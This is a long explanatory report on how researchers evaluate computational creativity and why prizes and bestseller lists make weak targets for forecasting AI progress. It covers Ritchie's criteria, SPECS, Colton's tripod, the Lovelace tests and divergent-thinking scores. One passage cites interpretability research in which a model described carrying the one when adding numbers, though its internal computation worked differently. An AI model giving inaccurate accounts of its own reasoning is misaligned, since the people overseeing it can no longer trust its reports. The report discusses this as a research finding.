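# Measuring machine creativity, and why prizes and bestseller lists make poor forecasting targets

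## What is being measured and what is being forecast

Researchers in computational creativity build programs that write stories, compose music, draw pictures or find theorems, and then try to work out how creative the results are. Forecasters interested in these programs put dates and probabilities on public events, such as a machine-made hit song or a prize for a machine-written novel, and treat those events as markers of how far artificial intelligence has come.

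A typical forecasting question, "When will AI write a bestselling novel?", combines three questions. Can a system write a book that is good enough, or at least saleable enough? Will someone publish such a book and disclose the machine's part in it? Will buyers, or judges in the case of a prize, reward it? The answers can differ. A company may have a system that could write the book but no interest in publishing fiction. If a publisher does release one, readers may refuse it because a machine wrote it, or buy it for the same reason, and in either case a forecaster could learn little about the prose from the sales figures.

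*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026 to daily sales records. The study ran the full text of each book through AI-detection software (Pangram, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales. Even so, they reached commercial scale, and over time they took more of the top sales ranks from books with no detected AI text. No book in the sample carried a statement about AI use.

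So buyers are already rewarding books that contain a good deal of machine text, while the people who publish those books keep quiet about it. This doesn't settle whether AI has written a bestseller, because a quarter of the text is a low bar for authorship and the detector may be wrong about any given book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in marketplace reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Two people who bet in 2023 on whether AI would write a bestseller could now argue indefinitely about who won.

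### What makes a work creative

Most psychologists who define creativity use what is called the standard definition, under which a creative product is both new and valuable. The value requirement excludes things that are merely new, such as a meaningless string of letters that has never occurred before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) quotes Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense".

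Novelty is how far a work differs from earlier work, so measuring it requires specifying which earlier work. Value is how good or useful a work is by the standards of its kind. For a romance novel, those are presumably the standards of romance readers, who may not agree with a prize jury. The phrase "of its kind" comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who argues that a new method of torture can be creative because it can be good as a method of torture without being good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value requirement altogether. They consider an elaborate torture device creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to work as torture.

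Value is the harder of the two to define. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose work on creativity and computers is the starting point for much of the field, thought nobody could count the meanings of "valuable". Tastes differ between groups and change with time. Her example is flared trousers, which people wore in the 1960s and were later reluctant to admit to wearing. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) advises researchers to name the audience for whom the work is supposed to be valuable, which is good advice for forecasters too.

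Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise as a third condition, so that creative ideas are "new, surprising, and valuable". An idea can surprise people by being improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It can also surprise them by fitting a familiar style when nobody had noticed that the style allowed it. The deepest surprise comes from an idea that seemed impossible because reaching it required changing the rules of the style. Boden's example elsewhere is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring at a time when chemists thought such molecules were open strings of carbon atoms.

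Surprise is easy to achieve on its own. Lamb and colleagues describe a study in which people rated random statements as more surprising than anything written by humans or computers, but the random statements did badly on every other criterion.

Boden also distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, however many others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, so far as anyone knows. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative, but the reverse is usually not true. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, so the remark is not H-creative, but it would be odd to deny that the girl had been imaginative.

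The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, a program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a large part of everything people have written. We can ask the girl whether she has read the play, but with a model someone has to search its inspiring set, meaning the works it was built from or trained on, for the idea or a near copy. Boden adds that if an adult had been steering the conversation, coaxing the girl towards figures of speech and perhaps supplying one or two of the key ideas, we might well withhold the credit. People who write long, detailed prompts do much the same to a model.

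The kind of novelty that matters depends on the domain. A newly produced theorem is of little use to mathematicians unless it is new to history, but a thriller can sell very well without containing anything new to history.

Creativity may also require intentionality, which for a machine means making its work for reasons of its own that it can act on and explain. In Gaut's standard example, you walk through a studio and knock over some pots of paint, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful picture. The picture is new, valuable and surprising, but Gaut denies that you were creative, because it was luck. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call the requirement behind this judgement the Intentional Agency Condition, under which one must act on goals that one consciously represents and wants in order to be creative.

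Pearson and colleagues think theorists should drop the condition. They argue that generative AI has no such goals, yet its output is not accidental, and both experts and ordinary speakers increasingly call it creative. To support the point about usage, they count uses of the phrase "creative AI", which rose steeply in books from about 2017. As Pearson and colleagues partly concede, the counts are weak evidence, because a writer who denies that AI can be creative also adds to the total. Their better argument is that when people call someone creative, they infer that the person has an ability and could produce more work of that quality. Intentions are one good sign of that ability, but there are others. This account also explains why the spilled paint doesn't count as creative, since nobody expects the visitor who spilled it to do as well again. The other camp, which includes the psychologist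 Mark Runco, replies that AI shows only "pseudo-creativity", and no amount of impressive output will change the mind of someone who holds that view.

A forecast about when AI will be "truly creative" depends on whether creativity requires intentions. A forecaster can avoid that dispute by predicting how many copies a book will sell, since sales can be counted whether or not the book's maker had intentions.

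### Four things to evaluate

Even people who agree on the definitions may be judging different things. In 1961 Mel Rhodes gathered forty definitions of creativity and noticed that they fell under four headings, which he called person, process, product and press. "Press" means the surroundings that press in on a creator, including the public that receives the work. Jordanous's *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity* applies the scheme to machines. One can evaluate the maker, how it works, what it makes, or how that work is received.

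Testing the maker means looking for traits or abilities in the system itself. A program called OROC passes a test that asks for unusual uses for everyday objects. It does this by comparing stored information about objects' functions and physical properties. But OROC does no other creative work, and Lamb and colleagues doubt that such a score indicates general creative ability in a machine.

The usual illustration of process is a thought experiment by the computer scientist Simon Colton. Two nearly identical paintings of dots hang in an exhibition. In one, the artist placed the dots at random, and in the other, their positions represent the artist's friendships. Colton expects buyers to prefer the second. Jordanous reasonably wonders whether that preference reflects creativity or just appeal.

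Patents are granted for inventions. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes an AI program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip in the early 1980s, for which a patent was awarded. The examiners had to decide whether the chip would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field, and they did not need to judge the program.

Reception differs from the others because it can change while everything else stays fixed. Van Gogh sold a single painting in his lifetime and became famous after his death. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi sees creativity as an interaction between a creator and a culture, and therefore accepts that a person's creativity can grow after death. Robert Weisberg, another psychologist, finds this hard to accept and would remove value from the definition of creativity to avoid it.

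Researchers have argued for years over whether creativity can be judged from the product alone. Graeme Ritchie held that it can, since we cannot see inside other people's heads and normally judge their creativity by what they make. He later allowed that the mechanism can matter for more theoretical research. Colton countered with the example of conceptual art, where the idea behind the work counts for more than the object. Someone who looked only at the object in Duchamp's *Fountain* would see a urinal. Jordanous adds that people asked to assess a product tend to make assumptions about how it was made, and that these assumptions affect their judgment, which is relevant to every experiment with human judges.

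Bestseller lists and literary prizes both measure reception, although prize jurors would probably say that they were judging the product. Forecasters usually want to know about the maker, and inferring the maker's creativity from a work's reception takes an argument. The psychologist Dean Simonton warned long ago that maker, process, product and reception need not agree, even for human beings. For instance, a creative process may lead to no creative product, and the public may dismiss a good product.

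### What a forecasting question contains

A forecasting question is a claim about the future that someone will eventually be able to mark true or false, and the forecaster assigns it a probability. The question also needs a deadline, resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding whether the event happened), and a person or body with the authority to apply them. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting site, require writers to define their terms, prefer authoritative published sources, and consider in advance what should happen if a source disappears or a case is borderline. Only the site's administrators may resolve a question, and Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes' work.

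If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to an AI novel reaching a certain list by the end of 2028 and none does, that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Only a long run of resolved questions can show whether the events a forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Vague questions are so harmful partly because they can't be clearly resolved and so can't be included in that run.

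Metaculus also asks question writers to consider whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely that the criteria had or had not come true, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. One of its examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, which is very nearly the problem of intentionality again. The remedy is operationalisation, which means replacing a vague idea with something that people can observe and count. For the decline of the United States as a world power, Metaculus suggests separate questions about the country's GDP rank, the standing of the dollar and the size of the public debt.

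Something is always lost when a broad question is replaced with measurable criteria. The most common abuse is a headline that is stronger or weaker than the criteria beneath it, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has an item for this. For example, "AI writes a bestseller" is a much stronger claim than "a book with more than 25% detected AI text enters the top hundred of its Amazon category".

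A prestige milestone is a forecast event defined by recognition, such as a prize, a chart place or a spot on a bestseller list. A feasibility question is about what someone could build with stated resources, whether or not anybody does. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put feasibility questions to 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, and told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. One task was to produce a new song that listeners could not tell from the work of a hit artist such as Taylor Swift. As a group, the researchers gave this at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. The question did not depend on a record label releasing the song or on anyone liking it.

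People find it hard to keep feasibility separate from adoption. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The even-odds date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two dates ought to be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much. They suggest that respondents may have read the occupations question as being about adoption despite the instruction, or that thinking through particular jobs first, as that group had to, may have led them to give later dates.

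Feasibility questions are harder to resolve than questions about chart positions, which anyone can look up. To find out what a laboratory could have done in a year if it had wanted to, someone has to build the system and test it, or find a proxy that everyone accepts.

As of late 2026, many of these capabilities are no longer in doubt. Machine-generated text is common in commercially sold books, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an estimate that more than half of the titles released on Amazon in 2025 contain some. Pearson and colleagues report that both lay people and experts judge the output of generative systems such as Midjourney for images and Suno for music to be creative.

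## Criteria for creative output and for intention

Pearson and colleagues found that people call generated songs creative. People don't usually apply a test when they do this, and researchers in computational creativity have been trying to supply one since about 2001. Some of their procedures need little more than the works themselves. Others need an account of how the program made the works, because their inventors think that creating involves acting for reasons, which a finished work rarely reveals.

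### Scoring what a program produces

Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist who had worked on a program that makes up punning riddles, argued for judging creativity from the product alone. One reason was that it is difficult to observe what goes on in other people's minds. Another was that if a researcher includes analogy-making in the definition of creativity, she can no longer test whether analogy-making programs do more creative work than others, because the definition already favors them. *Assessing Creativity* (Ritchie, 2001) therefore set out fourteen criteria that mention only a program's output and the examples the program was based on, and *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) added four more.

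The evaluator first collects everything the program produced, which Ritchie calls the result set, R. Judges then give each item x two scores between 0 and 1. Typicality, typ(x), measures how far x is an example of the intended kind of thing, and value, val(x), measures how good an example it is. Typicality mattered in 2007 because poetry programs could not reliably write texts that people would accept as poems, though it may seem unnecessary today.

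Next, the evaluator compares R with the inspiring set, I, which contains the works that guided the building of the program. Items in both sets are repeats, and items only in R, written R − I, are new.

Finally, the evaluator works out proportions and compares them with thresholds. An item counts as typical if typ(x) is at least α, as untypical if typ(x) is at most β, and as good if val(x) is at least γ. The fourth threshold, θ, is how large the proportion has to be. Write T(X), U(X) and V(X) for the typical, untypical and good items in a set X, and ratio(X, Y) for the number of items in X divided by the number in Y. The most useful criteria are then these:

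| Criterion | What the evaluator works out | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Share of the output that is typical | ratio(T(R), R) > θ |
| 4 | Share of the output that is good | ratio(V(R), R) > θ |
| 9 | Share of the inspiring set that the program reproduced | ratio(I ∩ R, I) > θ |
| 10a | Share of the output that is new | 1 − ratio(I ∩ R, R) > θ |
| 14 | Share of the output that is both new and good | ratio(V(R − I), R) > θ |
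| 16 | Share of the new items that are good | ratio(V(R − I), R − I) > θ |
| 18 | Share of the new items that are good and untypical | ratio(V(R − I) ∩ U(R − I), R − I) > θ |

A program does well on criterion 9 by copying, which looks perverse, but Ritchie was thinking of early work such as AM, a program that arrived at mathematical concepts. Even if AM had only rediscovered known concepts, showing that a computation could reach them would have been useful.

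Suppose a program writes ten poems, four of which are in its inspiring set. The share of new poems is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The judges score the six new poems 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the evaluator has set γ at 0.7. Three of the six are good, so criterion 16 gives 3/6, or 0.5, and criterion 14 gives 3/10. If θ is 0.5, the program passes criterion 10a but fails criterion 16, because the ratio has to exceed θ. If θ is 0.4, it passes both.

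The other choices matter as much:

| What the evaluator assumes | New (10a) | New and good, out of all ten (14) | Good, out of the new ones (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7, four poems in I | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| γ = 0.5, four poems in I | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| γ = 0.85, four poems in I | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| γ = 0.7, but the two best "new" poems turn out to be in I as well | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

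The only change in the last row is that someone has found an old anthology on the designer's shelf. The poems and scores stay the same.

Results from real evaluations depend just as much on the threshold. Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse, whose inspiring set was a single sixteenth-century sonnet. Volunteers scored 168 stanzas, of which 24% counted as good with the threshold at 0.7, 50% at 0.5 and 68% at 0.3. In a later study of a melody generator, Haenen and Rauchas first set the threshold at the middle of the judges' scale, and 16 of the 21 generated tunes cleared it. They then moved it to the average score that the same judges had given to human melodies, and 8 cleared it. The second threshold is better because it has a clear meaning, and Ritchie suggests that others might set theirs this way.

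He also objected that people had treated the list as a checklist in which every item counts equally. He had meant evaluators to choose from it, and some of the criteria conflict, since a program can hardly do well on both typical and untypical work. He came to think it might be better to report the proportions themselves, as a profile, than to turn each into a pass or a fail.

A single verdict still requires combining the scores, and the method of combining them can decide the result. Bhattacharjya's *Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems* compares adding with multiplying. If novelty has a weight of 0.7 in a weighted average, a work with perfect novelty and no quality, Kant's "original nonsense", scores 0.7. If the evaluator multiplies the two scores, it gets zero. Bhattacharjya then imagines a designer who can make a program's output more typical only by lowering its quality.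 With averaging, the designer should give up typicality entirely, but with multiplication the best setting can lie in between, depending on how much the output varies.

### An inspiring set the size of a library

Ritchie expected the inspiring set to be hard to identify for hand-built programs, because designers seldom write down which poems they had in mind. He thought that if a program learned from examples, its training set could reasonably serve as the inspiring set, and an evaluator could apply the criteria very precisely. Language models learn from examples, but this precision turns out not to help much.

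Criterion 10a counts a poem as a repeat only if the identical poem is in I. A model that changed one word in each of ten Shakespeare sonnets would therefore score a perfect 1. Ritchie acknowledged this weakness and proposed a repair, which is to choose a distance d and treat anything within d of a work in I as a repeat. But when I contains a large part of everything people have written, almost any competent love poem has a near neighbour somewhere in it. With a generous d the model has written nothing new, and with a strict one nearly everything it writes is new. So the choice of d does most of the work. (Programs that score novelty automatically face the same choice, and the next section deals with them.)

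The size of the set also changes what the criteria measure. Ritchie wanted to capture Boden's P-creativity, or newness to the maker, but when a model has trained on nearly everything, an idea that is new to the model is close to being new to history. This may be a fair standard, but it is much harder than the one we apply to most poets. If a model and Boden's twelve-year-old both came up with Shakespeare's image of sleep, only the girl would meet the criteria.

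Obtaining I is also difficult, because most companies do not publish their training text. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data for its OLMo models and, in 2025, a tool that finds passages in that data that match a model's output word for word. For the best-known commercial models, an outsider can only search the web and guess.

A related measure needs still more access. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, wanted to detect programs that designers had rigged to rediscover particular things. The evaluator removes a piece of the program's knowledge, reruns the program, and checks which good outputs have disappeared. If four of the lost outputs were repeats from the inspiring set and two were new, the measure for that piece of knowledge is 4/2, or 2. A figure above 1 means that the program used the knowledge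 more to reproduce old work than to find new work. This takes an afternoon with a small program, but a language model would have to be retrained without the texts in question, which only the developer could do and which would be very expensive for a large model.

A current language model meets Ritchie's typicality criteria at any sensible threshold, because its poems are plainly poems. Whether it meets his value criteria depends on the judges, and the blind experiments described later in the report provide evidence on this. Criterion 18 is the closest to what most people mean by creative, but whether a model meets it depends on β, γ and d, which have no agreed values.

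The main objection to this approach is that a stupid program could pass. Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, imagines a program called RASTER that fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with random black and white dots. It compares the result with a random picture from the web and keeps it only if the two nearly match. Everything RASTER keeps is a recognisable picture, and since the program has no inspiring set, everything counts as new. Most of the eighteen criteria either don't apply or become equivalent to one another, and RASTER passes the three that remain.

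RASTER would take an absurdly long time, though, because there are 2 to the power of 157,500 possible images of that size, a number with more than 47,000 digits. Ventura therefore suggests a nineteenth criterion, for efficiency, which measures the share of its total output that the program keeps. That seems right, and it applies beyond thought experiments, since a language model's user can generate a thousand poems and keep one. Ritchie's own defence is that he never offered the criteria as sufficient for creativity, and that he had already proposed comparing programs with a random generator as a baseline.

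### Saying what creativity means before testing for it

In her 2012 thesis, Anna Jordanous proposed SPECS, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems. The evaluator first defines creativity, both in general and in the field concerned, then states the standards for judging a system, and finally tests the system against those standards and reports the results.

For the general part of the definition, Jordanous offers fourteen components, which she found by analysing the words that academic papers on creativity use unusually often. They include originality, value, competence in the field, variety, independence, persistence, dealing with uncertainty, social interaction, the ability to evaluate one's own work, and "intention and emotion". The evaluator then decides how much each one matters in the field being evaluated. Improvising musicians care most about social communication,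 even more than playing the right notes. A model that composes a jazz solo from a written prompt, with nobody to play with, would therefore do badly on the component most important to them, even if the solo were good.

Jordanous tried the procedure on three programs that improvise music, GenJam, Voyager and GAmprovising. Three judges scored each program from 0 to 10 on every component. Bhattacharjya later grouped the fourteen scores under four headings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. GenJam scored 0.73 for product, 0.70 for process and 0.72 for person. Voyager, in second place, scored 0.48, 0.38 and 0.45, and beat GenJam only on how the program interacts with its surroundings, by 0.57 to 0.55. GenJam therefore ranks first under almost any weighting of the headings.

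SPECS has no pass mark, so a language model cannot pass or fail it. An evaluator could say that a named model, as a writer of detective stories, does well on competence and variety but poorly on independence, and then defend the standards behind that judgment. Researchers can still choose a definition that favors their own program, but Jordanous answers that they have to write it down where others can attack it, which most researchers had not been doing.

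In *Creativity vs quality*, Jordanous (2018) returns to her survey of 75 programs that researchers had presented as creative systems. The researchers discussed how creative the program was in 26 cases (35%). In 32 cases they tested only how good or accurate its output was, and in 16 they tested nothing. Even among 18 papers that used methods designed for evaluating creativity, only 10 used them for that purpose. One team proposed a "creativity metric" for a program that harmonises music, but the metric measured how closely the program could replicate its test set.

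Ordinary judges also confuse creativity with quality. When Jordanous asked people how creative the music programs were, several admitted that they were actually rating how much they liked the music. Jordanous thinks that quality is a necessary part of creativity but can't stand in for it, so a team that improves only the quality of its program's output may end up with a better program that is no more creative. In *Improbable Creativity*, Dorin and Korb go further and leave value out of the definition. In the version that Lamb and colleagues quote, creativity means introducing a framework that makes certain patterns likely when earlier frameworks made them unlikely. On that view a program could be highly creative even if nobody liked anything it made, which few prize juries would accept.

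Jordanous, in *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards*, proposed five standards for comparing methods of evaluating creativity: whether a method's findings are correct, whether they are useful to the program's builder, whether the method is faithful to what creativity is, how easy it is to use, and how many kinds of system it suits. She then sent evaluations of the music programs, with the names of the methods hidden, to people who build such programs. Al Biles, who made GenJam, ranked SPECS first and Ritchie's criteria third, while Bob Keller ranked Ritchie's criteria first and SPECS second. Both ranked a survey of people's opinions fourth out of five. They disagreed most about a method called the creative tripod, which Biles ranked second and Keller last.

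This entire ranking comes from two people. Jordanous, who ran the study, had invented one of the methods and concedes that the sample is too small for a comprehensive evaluation. The comments are more informative than the ranks. Biles pointed out that raters may interpret "typicality" and "value" differently in different fields, and one evaluator thought SPECS took a lot of learning.

### Skill, appreciation and imagination

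Simon Colton, who devised the tripod, built a mathematical discovery program called HR and an automated artist called The Painting Fool. He was content to judge HR by its output, but working on the paintings led him to the view that how an artist makes a picture affects what people think of it. His thought experiment about the dots rests on this view. Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, observes that this leaves machines in a vicious circle. Viewers assume that software can't be creative, so they think less of its pictures, and then they take the poor pictures as proof.

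Colton proposes looking for skill, appreciation and imagination in a program's behaviour. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would at best imitate other people. He says we should call a program creative if we perceive all three in it, and not if any is missing. The programmer and the audience may contribute them too, but that doesn't reduce the program's contribution.

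AARON, the painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, fails Colton's criteria. Colton is willing to call its scenes imaginative and its painting skilful, but AARON could not judge which of its pictures were good. Cohen looked through the output each morning and decided what to keep. The mathematics program HR does better. Given only the ability to multiply two numbers, it found within ten minutes that odd "refactorable" numbers are perfect squares. A number is refactorable if it is divisible by its number of divisors. For instance, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. HR also used measures of how interesting a concept was to decide what to work on next, which Colton counts as appreciation.

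A current language model has skill by any ordinary standard, and Colton's examples set a fairly low bar for imagination. Appreciation is the more debatable criterion. A model can criticise, rank and rewrite its own drafts, which AARON never could, and people can measure how good its rankings are. Ritchie suggested comparing a program's ratings of its own work with outside judges' ratings and expecting a high correlation if the program is creative. If a model's rankings agree with readers' preferences, it seems to me harder to deny that it has appreciation than to grant it, though the person who wrote the prompt often makes the final choice.

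Colton and Wiggins, in *Computational Creativity*, define the curation coefficient as the share of a program's output that the program's author thinks is fit to show. If a poet's program writes a thousand poems and the poet publishes the best one, the poet supplies the appreciation, and the program is at most a source of inspiration.

Ventura's RASTER is a problem for Colton's test too. Ventura argues that the program's random search amounts to imagination, its comparison with web pictures to appreciation, and its reliable production of recognisable images to skill. He reads Colton as claiming only that the three qualities are necessary, which would weaken the objection, but Colton's own wording is stronger. A better reply is that Colton's test concerns what people perceive, and few people who knew how RASTER works would perceive imagination in it. But if perception settles the matter, then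 good publicity can make a program creative, and Colton's team did write The Painting Fool's website in the program's own voice.

### Handing over the decisions

The FACE model, which Colton developed with John Charnley and Alison Pease, lists the decisions that a program makes for itself. E stands for an example, such as a poem; C for a concept, which is a recipe or template for producing examples; A for an aesthetic measure for judging them; and F for framing, such as a commentary explaining the work. A program may also invent a new method for producing any of these, though Colton and Wiggins said in 2012 that this rarely happened.

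Colton and Wiggins describe a poetry program that took on more of the creative decisions in stages. At first it only produced examples, by filling in a fixed template. Its builders then had it make its own templates, invent a measure of quality from a newspaper article and the mood of the day, and finally write a note on how and why it had turned the article into a poem. The poems got worse. They call this the latent heat effect, after the way melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. A program that takes on more of the decisions may not produce better work for some time, so anyone who judges it only by its work will miss the progress or see a decline.

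FACE has no pass mark either. A current language model can supply all four things in one conversation by proposing a verse form, setting out what would make a poem in that form good, writing the poem and explaining its choices. That earns a full score if FACE is used to describe what the program does. But Colton and Wiggins allow a commentary to include elements of fiction, as artists' statements often do. That is harmless if the commentary is there to add interest, but it makes the commentary useless as evidence of why the program did anything.

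### Output that the designers cannot explain

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), also wanted to examine how a machine produces its output. They thought that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, had encouraged programmers to build tricks. Their alternative, the Lovelace Test, is named after Ada Lovelace, who held in the nineteenth century that a computing machine could not originate anything. A system passes if it produces something through a process it can repeat, rather than a hardware fault, and neither its designers nor anyone with their knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

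Whether a language model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. Its designers know the architecture, the training procedure and every number in the network, and could in principle write out all the arithmetic that produced a given poem. If that counts as an explanation, no digital program can pass, because its designers could do the same. But the arithmetic doesn't show why the model chose one metaphor over another. If the designers must explain choices like that, language models pass easily, and so does a network that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

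Interpretability research can also change whether a model passes the Lovelace Test, because the test depends on whether a system's designers can explain its output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had already represented candidate words for its ending. When the researchers suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line ending in another. The model may therefore have passed the test on rhyme in 2024 and failed it in 2025 without changing. The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

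The main objection is that the test measures the designers' ignorance. A defender can reply that this was always the point, because if the designers can fully explain a poem, we are probably admiring their cleverness. This is a good reason to be suspicious of outputs the designers can explain, but it is no reason to credit the machine with the ones they can't. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), published on an advocacy site sceptical of machine minds, similarly argues that surprising results are not the same as creativity.

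Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the original test had no clear or measurable parameters, according to Research & Development World. His Lovelace 2.0 test of 2014 needs no knowledge of the designers. A human judge names a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets conditions for it. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The program passes if the judge agrees that the result is a story and meets the conditions. A human referee checks that an average human could reasonably manage the task.

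Current language models pass this test in seconds. Riedl allowed for this by letting the judge add conditions until the program fails, and the number of conditions it meets is its score. The objection is that this score measures how well a program follows instructions, since the story about the cat can be dull and derivative and still pass. Riedl left out surprise and value on purpose so that judges would disagree less, and an odd enough set of conditions does make copying unlikely. The test is a very good feasibility question for forecasters, but almost nobody would accept it as a test of intention.

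### Whose reasons?

Intentionality requires a system to have reasons of its own, to act on them and to explain them, and the evidence differs for each.

The couplets that Lindsey and colleagues studied are fairly good evidence that a model can act on something like a reason, since the rhyme it was aiming for shaped the words that came before. The same work also casts doubt on a model's ability to explain what it did. When the researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but its internal computation was quite different. If a model's account of a simple sum is unreliable, there is little reason to trust its account of how it wrote a poem. People also invent reasons after the fact, though, and we still call them creative.

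"Of its own" is the hardest part. Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton discuss it in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity* (2017). If we ask why a program painted a picture, and then why it had that aim, after a few rounds the answer is usually that a programmer or user wanted it. The three researchers looked for a system where the questions would end with the system itself. They drew on theories of living things that trace purpose to an organism's need to keep itself going. In these theories, things matter to an organism because it can cease to exist.

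A language model doesn't meet this criterion for intention, because its aims come from its training and its prompt, and writing a poem has no bearing on whether the model survives. One might object that the criterion amounts to being alive, and that human artists also work to commission and get their desires from genes and upbringing. Part of the reply is that the criterion is not specific to humans, since a very simple artificial creature that had to maintain itself could meet it while the most capable language model did not. That is consistent, but it also shows that this notion of intention is far from anything a reader would notice in a book.

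If Pearson and colleagues are right to drop the requirement, an evaluator can use a much simpler test and ask for ten more pictures as good as the first, though Runco's side would not accept the result.

### What an outsider can check

| Method | What an outsider can check | What needs access to the process |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie's criteria | Typicality and value of the output | Which works are new, if the training text is private |
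| SPECS | Whatever standards concern the work | Standards such as independence and intention |
| Creative tripod | Skill | Who chose the work, and from how many |
| FACE | The examples and the framing | Whether the program or a person supplied the concept and the measure of quality |
| Lovelace Test | Very little | What the designers can explain |
| Lovelace 2.0 | Everything, given use of the program | Nothing |

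Outsiders can judge a program much better if they can use it than if they have only a published work. With access, they can request a hundred poems, count the good ones and ask the program to rank them. Ritchie's proportions are meaningless for published work that somebody else has already selected from the program's output. To judge the program from a published book, a reader would need to know how many drafts it produced, who picked among them and how much an editor rewrote. Publishers who don't disclose their use of AI are unlikely to supply that information.

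## Creativity tests and automatic scores

Psychologists have been designing creativity tests for people since the 1950s. Most are divergent-thinking tests, which score how many different and unusual answers someone gives to an open question. These tests take a few minutes and produce a number, so researchers soon began giving them to language models. The models now do well, but it is less clear how their scores relate to the stories they write.

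### From answers to a score

In the Alternative Uses Task, people list as many uses as they can for a common object. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, people had six minutes to list uses for a pen. Fluency was the number of answers. Three raters marked each answer for originality from 1 to 5, and a person's originality score was the average. Flexibility was the number of categories the answers fell into. In *The impact of binaural beats on creativity*, for example, folding a paper hat and making origami both count as folding, while writing a note counts as writing, so someone who gave those three answers would get 3 for fluency and 2 for flexibility. Elaboration usually means how much detail the answers contain.

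The Torrance tests are based on the same four qualities but use a wider range of exercises. Test takers might imagine the consequences of an improbable event or complete an unfinished drawing, and raters score the results.

Some researchers score originality by how rare an answer is among the people taking the test, and these scores go out of date. Using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was once a rare answer, but by 2021 it was one of the most common, as Olson, Nahas and colleagues pointed out in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*. They proposed the Divergent Association Task, which needs no raters. People name ten nouns as different from each other as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones.

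The program uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Software called GloVe derived them from billions of web pages, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. If we think of each list as an arrow, the distance between two words is 100 × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between their arrows. Arrows pointing the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 100. One person's seven words had these distances:

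| | bag | bee | burger | feast | office | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 77 | | | | | |
| burger | 74 | 76 | | | | |
| feast | 85 | 77 | 61 | | | |
| office | 81 | 90 | 86 | 92 | | |
| shoes | 50 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 79 | |
| tree | 73 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

The 21 distances add up to 1,638, so their mean is 78, which is about an average score. Bag and shoes are the closest pair, and feast and office are the furthest apart. A list of body parts scored 50, and one that included hippo, prickle, tickets and violin scored 95. The words don't have to be useful for anything, so the test measures novelty but not value.

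### Models against people

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the test, and it scored 89.1, higher than 96.1% of people. The largest comparison is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), which tested 100,000 people against models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but the top half of the people had a higher average than any model. This last comparison slightly favors people, because the researchers chose the top half by their scores on the same test, which selects for luck as well as ability, and did not select each model's best lists in the same way.

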